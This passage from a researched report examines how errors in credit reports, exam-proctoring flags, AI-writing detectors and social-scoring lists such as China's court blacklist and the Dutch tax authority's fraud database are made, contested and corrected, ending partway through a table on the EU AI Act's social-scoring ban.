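Most of the gap between 5% and "under 1%" comes from counting different things. The FTC's 5% is a share of people, about 50 of the 1,001. As a share of reports, the figure is 2.2%, or about 65 of the 2,968, because someone with a serious error on one report often has none on the other two. Counting 25-point rises in credit score instead of changes of tier lowers it to 2%. PERC's figure is also a share of reports, although American Banker gave it as a share of consumers, and adjusting for undisputed errors raises it to 1.9%. Fair Isaac (FICO) argued in *Credit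 Reports Are More Reliable Than They Get Credit For* that the bureaus' funding was no reason to dismiss PERC's result. Fair Isaac sells scores based on these files, but it seems to have been right about that, judging by the FTC's numbers.

In the FTC study, 4.1% of people had at least one report whose score changed by 30 points or more, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three reports. Which figure matters depends on how lenders use the reports. A lender that takes the middle of three scores will often avoid the effect of one bad report, but a lender that buys a single report may get the bad one.

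A more serious weakness of both studies is that they used the dispute process to decide what counted as an error. Turner and colleagues note that some lenders change any entry that a customer disputes, whatever their records show, which makes errors look more common than they are. Others trust their own records over a customer's evidence, which hides errors. If Equifax had rejected Ines's dispute, her report would have counted as accurate.

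The FTC contacted some of these people again for a 2015 follow-up study. Of 121 people with an unresolved dispute, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still thought at least part of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Nobody established who was right, but 84 people are 8% of the original sample, so the study could have missed many errors. Deleted negative information had reappeared for only two people, or about 1% of those whose reports had changed.

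A later survey found a higher error rate, but its evidence is weaker. Ejaz (2021), in *Witness Statement of Syed Ejaz*, told Congress that 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers in a survey by the advocacy group Consumer Reports had found an error in their credit reports. But 29% had found wrong personal details, such as an address, and only 11% had found wrong account information. The survey relied on what volunteers reported, and people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. The FTC's 5%, though old, is still the best of these estimates of the share of Americans whose errors affect their access to credit. The three bureaus hold files on over 200 million people, so 5% would be ten million.

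### When the regulator stepped back

People who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB forwards the complaint to the credit bureau, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer. The credit bureau labels its answer as relief (usually a change to the report), an explanation, or an administrative response, which returns the complaint without addressing its substance.

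In 2022 the CFPB criticised the bureaus' investigations and issued guidance on how to improve them. Relief rates rose over the next few years to about ten times their 2020 level. In February 2025 the Trump administration put Russell Vought in charge of the agency, and he soon ordered it to stop nearly all of its work. The agency later froze investigations and dropped cases. In July 2024 it had approved an action over TransUnion's dispute handling, but it never brought that action.

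ProPublica compared the bureaus' responses to complaints before and after the change. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had accepted its consent order days before the new administration took office, had no similar drop.

In June 2025, Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, complained to the CFPB that the three credit bureaus had listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. Her score had dropped by about 85 points, and she had already disputed the entry with the bureaus twice. All three replied that they had verified the debt, but they didn't address her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she wasn't responsible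 for the loan. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, file large numbers of them. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel. The CFPB also blames bots and credit-repair firms for flooding the system with complaints.

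### Did weaker enforcement cause the fall?

The timing suggests that it did, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a bureau's relief rate could change because it labelled responses differently, even if it treated people the same way. In June 2026 the CFPB said that the bureaus had been using different definitions of relief, and its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says that companies' most common labelling mistake was to choose "explanation" when the person had received relief.

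Another explanation is the growth in complaints. The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints of all kinds in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. If complaints about Experian grew at the same pace, none of the additional ones had merit, and Experian helped as many people as before, its relief rate would have fallen from 20% to about 10%. Instead, it fell below 1%. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also shows that Experian closed fewer complaints with relief and gave more administrative responses. An increase in complaints without merit could explain a halving of the relief rate like TransUnion's, but Equifax presumably faced much the same increase.

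The three bureaus together reported relief for 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Experian granted almost none in 2025, so nearly all of that year's relief must have come from the other two.

Experian is the hardest case to explain by fear of the regulator alone. It had the steepest fall even though the CFPB's lawsuit over its dispute handling has continued throughout. Law360 reported in March 2025 that the agency had asked to pause the case and that a judge had refused. Perhaps Experian expected the case to come to nothing, or perhaps a pending lawsuit has less effect than an order with deadlines and five years of oversight. Three companies are too few to tell. Equifax's order also doesn't specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB.

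A relief rate also can't show whether the bureau's answers were right, since a bureau that deleted every disputed default would score 100%. A better study would compare how the three bureaus handled the same complaint. ProPublica found one such case, in which a Texan reported a fraudulent account to all three. Equifax granted relief, and the other two did not. Comparing thousands of these cases would rule out differences between complainants as an explanation for any gap between the bureaus, but somebody would still have to investigate a sample to learn which bureau was right.

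The comparison shows how much discretion the bureaus have. Between 2024 and 2025, the chance of relief at one bureau fell by a factor of about twenty, even though people had the same right to dispute under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Disputes by the million

Credit-reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The agency blames credit-repair firms, social media influencers, and AI tools that can file complaints for people. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, thinks the main cause is inaccurate files and poor investigations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). Both could be right. If some lenders remove any entry that a customer disputes, customers have a reason to dispute true entries as well as false ones, and with AI each additional dispute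 takes almost no effort to write, though it still costs money to investigate.

The bureaus therefore filter incoming disputes, and the filters wrongly reject some genuine ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 disputes come from credit-repair firms that hide their involvement. A filter that rejects 90% of those and 20% of the ten genuine disputes rejects 83 in total, 81 of them from the firms. The bureau could truthfully say that 98% of its rejections were justified, even though one in five people with a genuine dispute would get a postcard like Sheppard's. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee have both found that the bureaus' filters were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

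The CFPB now tells people to dispute an entry with the bureau before complaining to the agency, and it is considering letting bureaus return complaints from anyone who hasn't. Such a rule would depend on the bureaus' records of past disputes, which look unreliable. About 90% of complainants say they have already tried the bureau. The CFPB found that from 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed this about as often as consumers claimed it, while Equifax confirmed it in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. The three companies' complainants are unlikely to have differed that much. At Equifax, staff had to piece together earlier disputes from several systems.

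### Who can make a bureau investigate?

Federal pressure has weakened but not disappeared. The CFPB dismissed six credit-reporting cases but kept the one against Experian, according to the law firm Goodwin's review, *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The two sides in that case are still exchanging evidence, according to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed a complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025. In August the agency announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Reporters will no longer be able to read new complaints like the Texan's.

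State attorneys general can enforce the federal Act. In 2015, 32 of them reached a settlement with the bureaus that covered disputes and files that mix up two people. In June 2026 the National Consumer Law Center urged attorneys general to enforce the Act again in *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*. About half the states also have their own credit-reporting laws, but federal law overrides some state rules, and it is often unclear which.

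Private lawsuits, the other route, suit some errors better than others. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million over a coding error that had produced wrong scores for three weeks in 2022. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, reports that the settlement covers around four million people, which works out at about $25 each before any legal fees. They could sue together because one mistake had affected them all, whereas a failed dispute usually depends on one person's documents. Some federal courts also excuse a bureau if the dispute is "legal", and a bureau might well argue that who owes an ex-husband's loan is a legal question.

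In October the National Consumers League's *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026) asked Congress for a law that would force the bureaus to resolve errors quickly and accurately. The bureaus already have a duty to investigate, but they have little reason to spend money on it, because lenders buy the reports and Ines can't take her file elsewhere. If a proper investigation costs $10 and one in five uncovers an error, each correction costs the bureau $50. If only one in a thousand people with an uncorrected error wins a case, investigating saves the bureau money only when each of those cases would cost it more than $50,000.

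Requiring bureaus only to resolve disputes quickly would be a mistake, because they can do so without investigating, either by accepting whatever the lender replies or by deleting the entry. Equifax did both, and in some cases it failed to investigate in time and deleted entries whether or not the lender had confirmed them. Fining bureaus every time they refuse a correction would encourage more deletions, including of accurate records of defaults, and credit-repair firms would be the first to benefit.

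A right to dispute errors does little unless someone makes the credit bureau investigate, which requires checking whether its answers to disputes are correct. This needn't be expensive. A regulator could trace 400 randomly chosen Equifax disputes a year, about one in 23,000, back to the original payments and documents. That would be enough to estimate the share of wrong answers to within five percentage points.

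## What does exam proctoring software show about flags and accusations?

Exam proctoring software gathers its own evidence through a student's webcam, microphone and computer, and usually keeps a recording, whereas a credit bureau relies mostly on what lenders tell it. A mistaken flag should therefore be easier to correct than a false debt, because someone can watch the video. In practice, this depends on whether anyone watches it before accusing the student, and on who has to prove their case.

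### Why institutions want proctoring

When students compete for grades, cheating harms the honest ones. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, note that an American law student's course grade usually depends mostly on one final exam, graded on a tight curve. They also cite a meta-analysis in which scores on proctored and unproctored tests differed by 0.20 standard deviations.

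Suppose the gap arises because one student in five cheats when nobody is watching, and cheating raises their score by one standard deviation. If the top 10% of scores earn an A, an honest student's chance of an A falls from 10% to just under 6%, while a cheater's chance is 28%. Cheating on licensing exams can also do the public a lot of harm, by letting incompetent lawyers and doctors practice.

California held its first remote bar exam in 2020, during the pandemic. Amy Nuñez, the state's director of admissions for lawyers, defended it in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) by saying that the alternative was to halt the exam altogether.

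### From webcam to suspicion score

Proctoring software can use face detection to check whether there is a face in the picture, and face recognition to check whether it belongs to the person who registered. Programs also listen for voices. According to *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring*, Honorlock's software reacts to phones, open textbooks, dimmed lights, phrases such as "Hey Siri" and students who look away before answering. It alerts a human proctor, and the company stores the video for a year.

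Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, applies a secret formula to combine its flags into a "priority score" of low, medium or high. Flags can include a lost internet connection or poor video. Instructors get a report with the high-priority students at the top. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, describe this process and test its results.

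The wording of a flag can hide an inference. For example, "missing from frame" implies that the student was out of view, when the software only failed to find a face for a minute. The student may have been sitting there in poor light the whole time.

### Does anyone watch the video?

Vendors say people decide whether someone cheated. Proctorio told US senators that its software makes no inaccurate determinations about cheating because it makes none. ExamSoft, which supplied the software for California's bar exam, says a human proctor reviews each recording without knowing what the AI flagged, and the client then decides.

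In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling fully automated proctoring, after its own research found that only about 10% of faculty members watched the video of students whom the software had flagged. An audit at the University of Iowa found that 14% of faculty analysed the results they got from Proctorio. EFF, a US digital rights group that campaigns against proctoring software, concludes that instructors have been punishing students based on the software's flags alone. Some probably have, but the figures would be just as low if most instructors had ignored the flags.

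Official records may not show which happened. At the University of Louisville, where Yoder-Himes and colleagues work, the software was never the main evidence in a reported misconduct case and was supporting evidence in only three. But instructors there and elsewhere told the researchers that they often used it to identify cheating and rarely reported those cases to a committee. If an instructor lowers a student's grade without reporting it, the student has no case to appeal.

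### Who gets flagged

Yoder-Himes and colleagues collected Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students from one exam in each of four large science courses in autumn 2020. They sorted the students by skin tone, using the photograph each student took at the start.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
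| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

"Missing from frame" accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in flags between the darker and lighter groups, so face detection is the obvious suspect. Black students also had higher priority scores than white students. Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin had 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin. (There were only 24 women in the darker group.)

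The researchers looked for innocent explanations in the university's remaining videos of 298 students. They found no significant differences between groups in apparent cheating, noise or leaving the frame. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more often lit from behind or from the side, which makes a face harder to detect, but the researchers doubted that this could explain such large gaps. However, they recorded only whether students left the frame, not how often, so they couldn't fully rule out a difference in movement.

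The score was also poor at finding cheats. Reviewers saw possible cheating by 12 students, eight of whom had a low priority score. An instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority videos would have watched about 65 and found four of the 12. Twelve is a small number, though, and reviewers can miss cheating too.

Burgess and colleagues tested face recognition instead. 99 of the 180 top American law schools used Examplify, ExamSoft's exam program, which relied on a free, publicly available recognition model. The researchers ran that model on four collections of photographs and measured how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. The failure rate averaged 11.5% and ranged from 0.7% on one collection to 22% on another. A failed match could keep students out of their exam or flag them during it, since Examplify can repeat the check throughout.

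The differences by race weren't consistent. In one collection, the model failed on 20% of comparisons for Black people and 13% for white people. In another, the rates were 23% and 22%, and in a third, with very few errors, white people had the higher rate. These were research photographs labeled by race, not skin tone, and none came from a real exam. The study supports a narrower claim than Louisville's: the model's error rate depends heavily on the conditions in which a picture is taken, and under some conditions it is higher for Black people. Other models less often failed to match the right person, but the one with the fewest failures also accepted a stranger's face in 42% to 83% of comparisons.

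In an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, published in 2021, Bergmans and colleagues tested whether Proctorio catches students who cheat. Of 30 computer science students, six were told to cheat and five to act nervously but work honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and a human reviewer caught one. Six cheaters are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A system that catches 39% of cheaters would still miss all six about one time in 20. Computer science students may also be harder to catch than others.

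Most of the Twente students nevertheless thought that proctoring would deter cheating, and the researchers compared proctoring to a placebo. Yoder-Himes and colleagues also suggest that the software may work better as a deterrent than as a detector. That would weaken the case for acting on the scores, because if the benefit comes from students' belief that someone might be watching, a university can get most of that benefit without accusing anyone because of a priority score.

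### What happened to 3,190 flags

Before California's October 2020 bar exam, civil liberties lawyers asked about bias in the face recognition. The State Bar of California (2020) replied that "several independent layers of human review" would deal with it, and that nobody would have to stop their exam because of a flag.

The software flagged 3,190 (36%) of the exam's 8,920 online examinees. Staff then sent 432 people (429 according to Bloomberg Tax) a "Chapter 6 notice" that the State Bar believed they may have broken the exam rules. On 8 January 2021 the State Bar announced that it had affirmed 47 notices and that six were still pending, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. It had therefore dropped 379 notices (88%), and the 47 people whose notices it affirmed were 1.5% of those flagged.

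Nuñez said that 3,000 flags were "not alarming" for an exam of that size. That is reasonable if staff only use flags to choose which videos to watch, since cheating at this exam was probably rare and most flags were bound to be false. The 379 dropped notices are harder to defend, because each one went to an examinee. One recipient, already a lawyer at a large firm, was told that her eyes might have been out of view for a prolonged period. Another, whose computer had crashed during the first essay and who had been on the phone to technical support, received a notice for using an electronic device.

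The notices gave people ten days to respond. According to EFF, they contained only short summaries, such as "No audible sound was detected", and recipients couldn't see the video before replying. The State Bar's rules required it to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, but recipients had to defend themselves first, without knowing what the evidence was. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that anyone who appealed would have their score held back and couldn't take the February exam while they waited, so an innocent person could reasonably decide not to appeal.

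The State Bar says that staff reviewed flagged videos before sending notices. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for several recipients, believes nobody did. The 3,190 flags were reduced to 432 notices, but sorting them by type of flag could have done that without anyone watching a video. One of Joyce's clients received a notice saying he was "not present" during exams he had completed, an error that even a quick look at the recording should have prevented.

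Other states used the same vendor that October and accused far fewer people. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees. Texas had 1,116 and sent fewer than 20 notices. California sent notices to 4.8% of its examinees, about 19 times the share that New York investigated. Californians are unlikely to have cheated that much more, so most of the difference probably came from what each state chose to do with a flag.

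The review did work, quickly resolving nearly all the notices by early January. But "affirmed" meant only that someone had broken a rule, and the rules covered much more than cheating, as they still do. Under the State Bar of California's *2024 Chapter 6 Notice Guidelines Administrative Hearings*, someone who leaves the webcam's view outside a scheduled break gets a zero for that session and is referred to the unit that decides whether applicants have the moral character to practise law. The same applies if their video or audio fails because their computer didn't meet the minimum requirements. The guidelines call both violations "indisputable" and allow no hearing for them, although a person suspected of cheating can have one.

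Staff still have to affirm each notice, so they can reject a false one. If they affirm a false notice, the examinee has no hearing at which to argue that the software failed to detect a face. Beyond the zero on that one exam, the referral becomes part of a separate judgement about the person's character.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21. Proctorio's webcam check showed her messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and she ended up working with a lamp shining in her face. She complained to the university, which said that other students had login problems too. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university also asked Proctorio, which replied that an external investigation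 had found nothing wrong.

Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings on discrimination aren't binding. She had no access to the software or to other students' login records, so she could hardly have proved that it treated her differently. But in December 2022 the institute decided that her experience, together with research showing that such software generally performs worse on darker skin, was enough to create a presumption of discrimination. The burden of proof then moved to VU, which had ten weeks to show otherwise, according to PrivacyWeb's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd*.

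In October 2023, the institute accepted VU's analysis of login data. In its final ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), it found that Pocornie had no more trouble than other students, and that the trouble she did have was due to causes such as a poor connection or her glasses. The institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

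In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio says that Pocornie got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay that ended when she adjusted or removed her glasses. It also says that poor lighting affects users of every skin colour and that an outside audit found no significant bias.

Login times are good evidence about delays but weaker evidence about whether some students needed a lamp to log in. A student who has learned that she needs a bright light in her face may log in as fast as everyone else. Pocornie said after the ruling that her white fellow students hadn't needed a lamp. To test that, VU would have had to ask students what they did to pass the check, or run the software on different faces in the same light.

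The institute did find discrimination in how VU handled her complaint. The university took seven months to deal with it, a delay the institute attributed to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its procedures, but said only that it had handled the complaint without sufficient care. Proctorio then ended its contract with VU over the complaint handling, its chief executive announced (Olsen, *Our Commitment to Our Principles*). The institute didn't fault VU for relying on Proctorio's assurances under the pressure of the pandemic, though a university buying the same kind of software today would have a harder time using that excuse.

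Statistics might not settle the next case either. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a study for the same institute (in Dutch, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens), concludes that quantitative fairness tests can contribute to an assessment of discrimination but can't prove or prevent it by themselves.

### Proving that you wrote your own essay

An examinee in California had a video recording that someone might review, but AI-writing detectors provide no comparable evidence to check. They estimate from the text alone how likely it is that a language model wrote it, and a student who disagrees can only point to the same text.

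In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University (ACU) had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. A detector made by Turnitin had flagged many of the students. The university asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they hadn't used AI. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes she missed out on one because of it.

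ACU said the figures were substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating, including any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025. If the ABC's total is roughly right, the university cleared about 1,500 cases. The number of innocent students could be higher, because a student who wrote an essay straight onto a laptop and cleared the browser history would have had little evidence to offer.

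AI-text detectors have improved. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one, and the best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero. They didn't test Turnitin's tool, so their result doesn't show whether ACU's flags were right.

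The few students whom a very good detector wrongly flags are worse off than they would be with a less accurate one, because the university has more reason to believe the software. A clean search history can't settle the matter, since a careful cheat would hand one over too. The university could instead ask the student why they chose a source, what they cut from the essay, and how they would answer an objection. Some honest students will do badly under that pressure, and some cheats will have prepared, but a student who did the work can usually answer these questions.

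## What does social scoring show about combining records from different parts of life?

In California, leaving the webcam's view during the bar exam can also count against someone in the separate review of their character. Social scoring goes much further, because an organisation uses records of how someone behaved in one setting to penalise them in an unrelated one, for example by refusing a flat to a person who returned library books late.

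### What sharing does to an error

Suppose that ten organisations, such as an employer, a landlord and a bank, each keep a file on the same person, and that each file has an independent 2% chance of containing a false entry. If each organisation penalises the person only for bad entries in its own file, the person can expect 0.2 wrongful penalties. If all ten share their files and penalise anyone with a bad entry in any of them, the person has an 18% chance of having at least one false entry, which would bring ten penalties. The expected number of wrongful penalties is then 1.8, about nine times as many.

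Penalties can also lead to new entries that are true. If Petra loses her flat because of the "suspected false delivery" flag, she may miss a loan payment while she looks for a new flat. Deleting the flag would still leave the missed payment on her file.

Even an accurate record loses most of its value as evidence when it is used for a different kind of decision. A flag from Petra's company is useful evidence about a delivery but probably very weak evidence about whether a courier will pay rent. Suppose that one tenant in 20 stops paying, and that couriers who would stop paying are 10% more likely to have a flag than those who wouldn't. A landlord who turns away 1,000 flagged applicants then avoids about 55 who would stop paying, compared with 50 if the landlord turned away 1,000 at random. The other 945 flagged applicants would have kept paying.

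Some conduct does carry over. A landlord has reason to care about unpaid rent at a previous address, and perhaps about unpaid loans.

### Why a government might bundle records

The economist Jean Tirole explains in *Digital Dystopia* (2021) how combining unrelated records can give a government or a platform control over people. Most of us care much more about whether a stranger is honest than about their politics. If we only have a score that mixes the two, we have to react to both.

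In an invented example, 80% of people are honest in business, 10% criticise the government, and critics are as honest as everybody else. Only people who are both honest and uncritical get a good score, so 28% of people get a bad one. Only 29% of people with bad scores are honest, so even a shopkeeper with no interest in politics would sensibly avoid them. If just 1% of people are critics, that share falls to 4%, so an honest critic looks more suspicious when criticism is rarer.

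Tirole finds that bundling works best where people are politically docile and have weak ties to one another. People who know each other well can ignore the score. A government can strengthen its control by letting friends' behaviour affect a person's score, but this damages society because people drop friends who might lower their score. In the shopkeeper example, publishing separate scores for honesty and politics would remove the pressure, since the shopkeeper would look only at the honesty score.

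### China's lists

China's social credit system consists of many separate lists and databases, aimed largely at companies. It has no single national score for individuals, although many descriptions make it sound like Tirole's model. Courts and officials make most of the entries, so much of the system involves no AI.

Chinese regulators keep issuing new lists and rules. According to Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), the market regulator's revised blacklist rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The financial regulator's blacklist rules followed on 1 October. Lexis China's *NFRA Seeks Comments on Interim Provisions* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the financial regulator's rules, which provided for notice before listing, a procedure for objections, and removal after three years. The central bank runs a separate database of loans. The government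 is also planning a common framework for credit evaluation, but Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes it as covering companies.

The list that affects individuals most is kept by the courts and names people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. People on it can't buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Under a practice called joint punishment, other agencies can add their own penalties without having looked at the case.

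Some cities have tried giving residents actual scores. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points, adding points for good deeds and subtracting them for offences such as traffic violations. These experiments were local, so a Rongcheng score had no effect in Shanghai.

The central government has since tried to limit what officials may record and punish. In April 2026 it issued a catalogue of 13 categories of public credit information and a list of 14 punitive measures, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

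### The case for joint punishment

Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the loser hides the money. Suppose a trader owes a supplier 50,000 yuan and the court has a one-in-five chance of finding the trader's hidden savings. Hiding them costs the trader 10,000 yuan on average, while paying costs 50,000. Paying becomes the better choice if traders who don't pay are also banned from travel, and this trader would give more than 40,000 yuan to avoid the ban. The court can't enforce the ban by itself, but airlines and railways can help because they check every passenger's identity.

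One can also argue that the travel ban doesn't penalise the debtor in an unrelated setting, because someone who can afford to fly could pay the supplier instead. This is a reasonable defence of limits on expensive purchases, but a much weaker defence of penalties that stop a debtor from earning, since those make repayment less likely.

The argument also assumes that the debtor has money. Barring people from trains can't make them pay if they have none. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), says that courts now try to separate debtors who refuse to pay from those who can't, and to help the "honest but unfortunate". The defence depends on that distinction, which requires courts to investigate each debtor's means before listing them.

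### How a Chinese record ends

In June 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for "credit repair", the procedure for ending a bad record early. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, turned it into detailed rules that took effect on 1 April 2026. A law firm's briefing, CMS's *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025), lists three classes of entry:

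| Class | Examples | Time on public display |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, small fines | Often none, at most 3 months |
| General | Large fines, confiscation | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, revoked licences, blacklisting | 1 to 3 years |

After the minimum period, a company can apply for repair through the government's Credit China website. It must have corrected its conduct, met all its obligations and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It should get an answer within ten working days, or twenty in a complex case. A successful application ends the public display, stops the platform from sharing the entry and requires agencies to lift the penalties. Entries about individuals should not normally appear on the website.

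Repair is a form of recourse, but a company that did nothing wrong needs to contest the entry instead. A city in Henan province circulated the full text of the rules in 舞钢市社会信用体系建设领导小组办公室's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026). They allow the company to object, but the body that made the entry also decides the objection, normally within seven working days of accepting it for review. If the company appeals against the underlying penalty, the entry generally stays on display during the appeal.

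The rules are stronger on making sure corrections reach every copy of a record. Private firms that take records from the Credit China website must keep their copies up to date, and if a copy differs from the website's version, the website's version prevails. The website's operator can cut off a firm whose slow updates harm someone. Petra would need a rule like this if five delivery companies had each copied a false entry about her.

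China still has no general social credit law unifying these rules. The government published a draft in November 2022, and CMS reports no further news of it.

The central bank separately offered a one-time amnesty for small late payments, which normally stay visible for five years, the journalist 贺 (2025) notes in *央行发布一次性信用修复政策 个人“免申即享*. According to the People's Bank of China, the amnesty covered overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) that arose between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025, if the person repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. Nobody had to apply. Late payments repaid by 30 November 2025 disappeared from credit reports on 1 January 2026, and those repaid later disappeared by the end of the month after repayment.

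GMT8 Press' *In the Beijing area, over one million entities* (2026) reports that the bank's Beijing branch counted more than a million cases of people benefiting there and over 10 billion yuan of renewed credit. These figures show how many records changed, but not whether the amnesty was a good idea. Chile's experience suggests that borrowers with clean records might have paid for it. Economic Daily reports that agents were using forged documents and exaggerated promises to sell "credit repair", but borrowers who knew that the relief was free and automatic had no reason to pay them.

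### Wrongful listing and public support

Economic Daily also reports that the courts added 2.34 million listings to their list in 2025, while credit repair removed 2.67 million. The list therefore shrank, but these totals don't show how many listings were mistakes, because the removals include both people who finally paid and people the courts should never have listed.

A case that Human Rights Watch described in 2017 shows how a mistake can happen. A lawyer, Li Xiaolin, could not buy a plane ticket home from a work trip because a court had put him on the list. The court had ordered him to apologise to someone and judged his written apology insincere. The airline's computer treats that opinion about his sincerity in the same way as the fact of an unpaid debt.

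Surveys have nevertheless found strong support. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Some people may have been afraid to criticise a government policy, though 19% felt able to say they neither approved nor disapproved. In a later experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, Chinese students who learned that the government could use social credit for repression supported it less. The 80% therefore partly reflects support for catching fraudsters and debtors, which most people anywhere would favour.

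### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

From 2013 to 2020 the Dutch tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. The signals came from the authority's own systems, other public bodies and third parties, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. About 270,000 people ended up in the database. The Dutch data protection authority found that staff had instructions to consider nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud.

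The tax authority didn't tell people they were on the list. They began to find out only after it shut the database down, so for years nobody could dispute an entry. An unproven suspicion in one department could also affect how other departments treated them. If one department suspected somebody of claiming a false deduction, others could check that person more closely, or the authority could refuse them a payment plan or a debt settlement. Information from the list also reached other public bodies.

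In this case, people who already owed more than they could pay at once were refused a payment plan because of a fraud signal that may not have been investigated. Such a refusal might be defensible if the fraud had been proven.

The data protection authority concluded that the FSV had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million, including €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information. The total was the largest fine the data protection authority had imposed until then, but it came to about €14 for each person listed, and one part of the state paid it to another.

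The finance ministry later offered compensation to some of the people affected, but it told one person by letter that their registration didn't entitle them to any. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that this letter was a decision courts could review. A refusal of compensation was therefore easier to challenge than the original entry had been.

### What the EU prohibits

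Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring by governments and private companies. Recital 31 of the Act cites discrimination and the exclusion of whole groups as reasons for the ban. The ban applies only when three conditions all hold.

First, the ban applies only if somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system. Staff filled in the FSV themselves, so the ban would probably not apply to a list like it unless an AI system then scored the entries.

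The system must also evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret this broadly. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and the score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Petra's flag would count, but a single rating from one occasion generally wouldn't.

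Finally, the score must lead, or be able to lead, to worse treatment that either happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough to count as worse treatment. Because unjustified or disproportionate treatment can occur within a single setting, the ban is wider than the usual idea of social scoring. The score needn't be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays an important enough part, and it may come from a different organisation than the one using it.

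The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Prohibited | Allowed, if lawful and proportionate |
|---|---|
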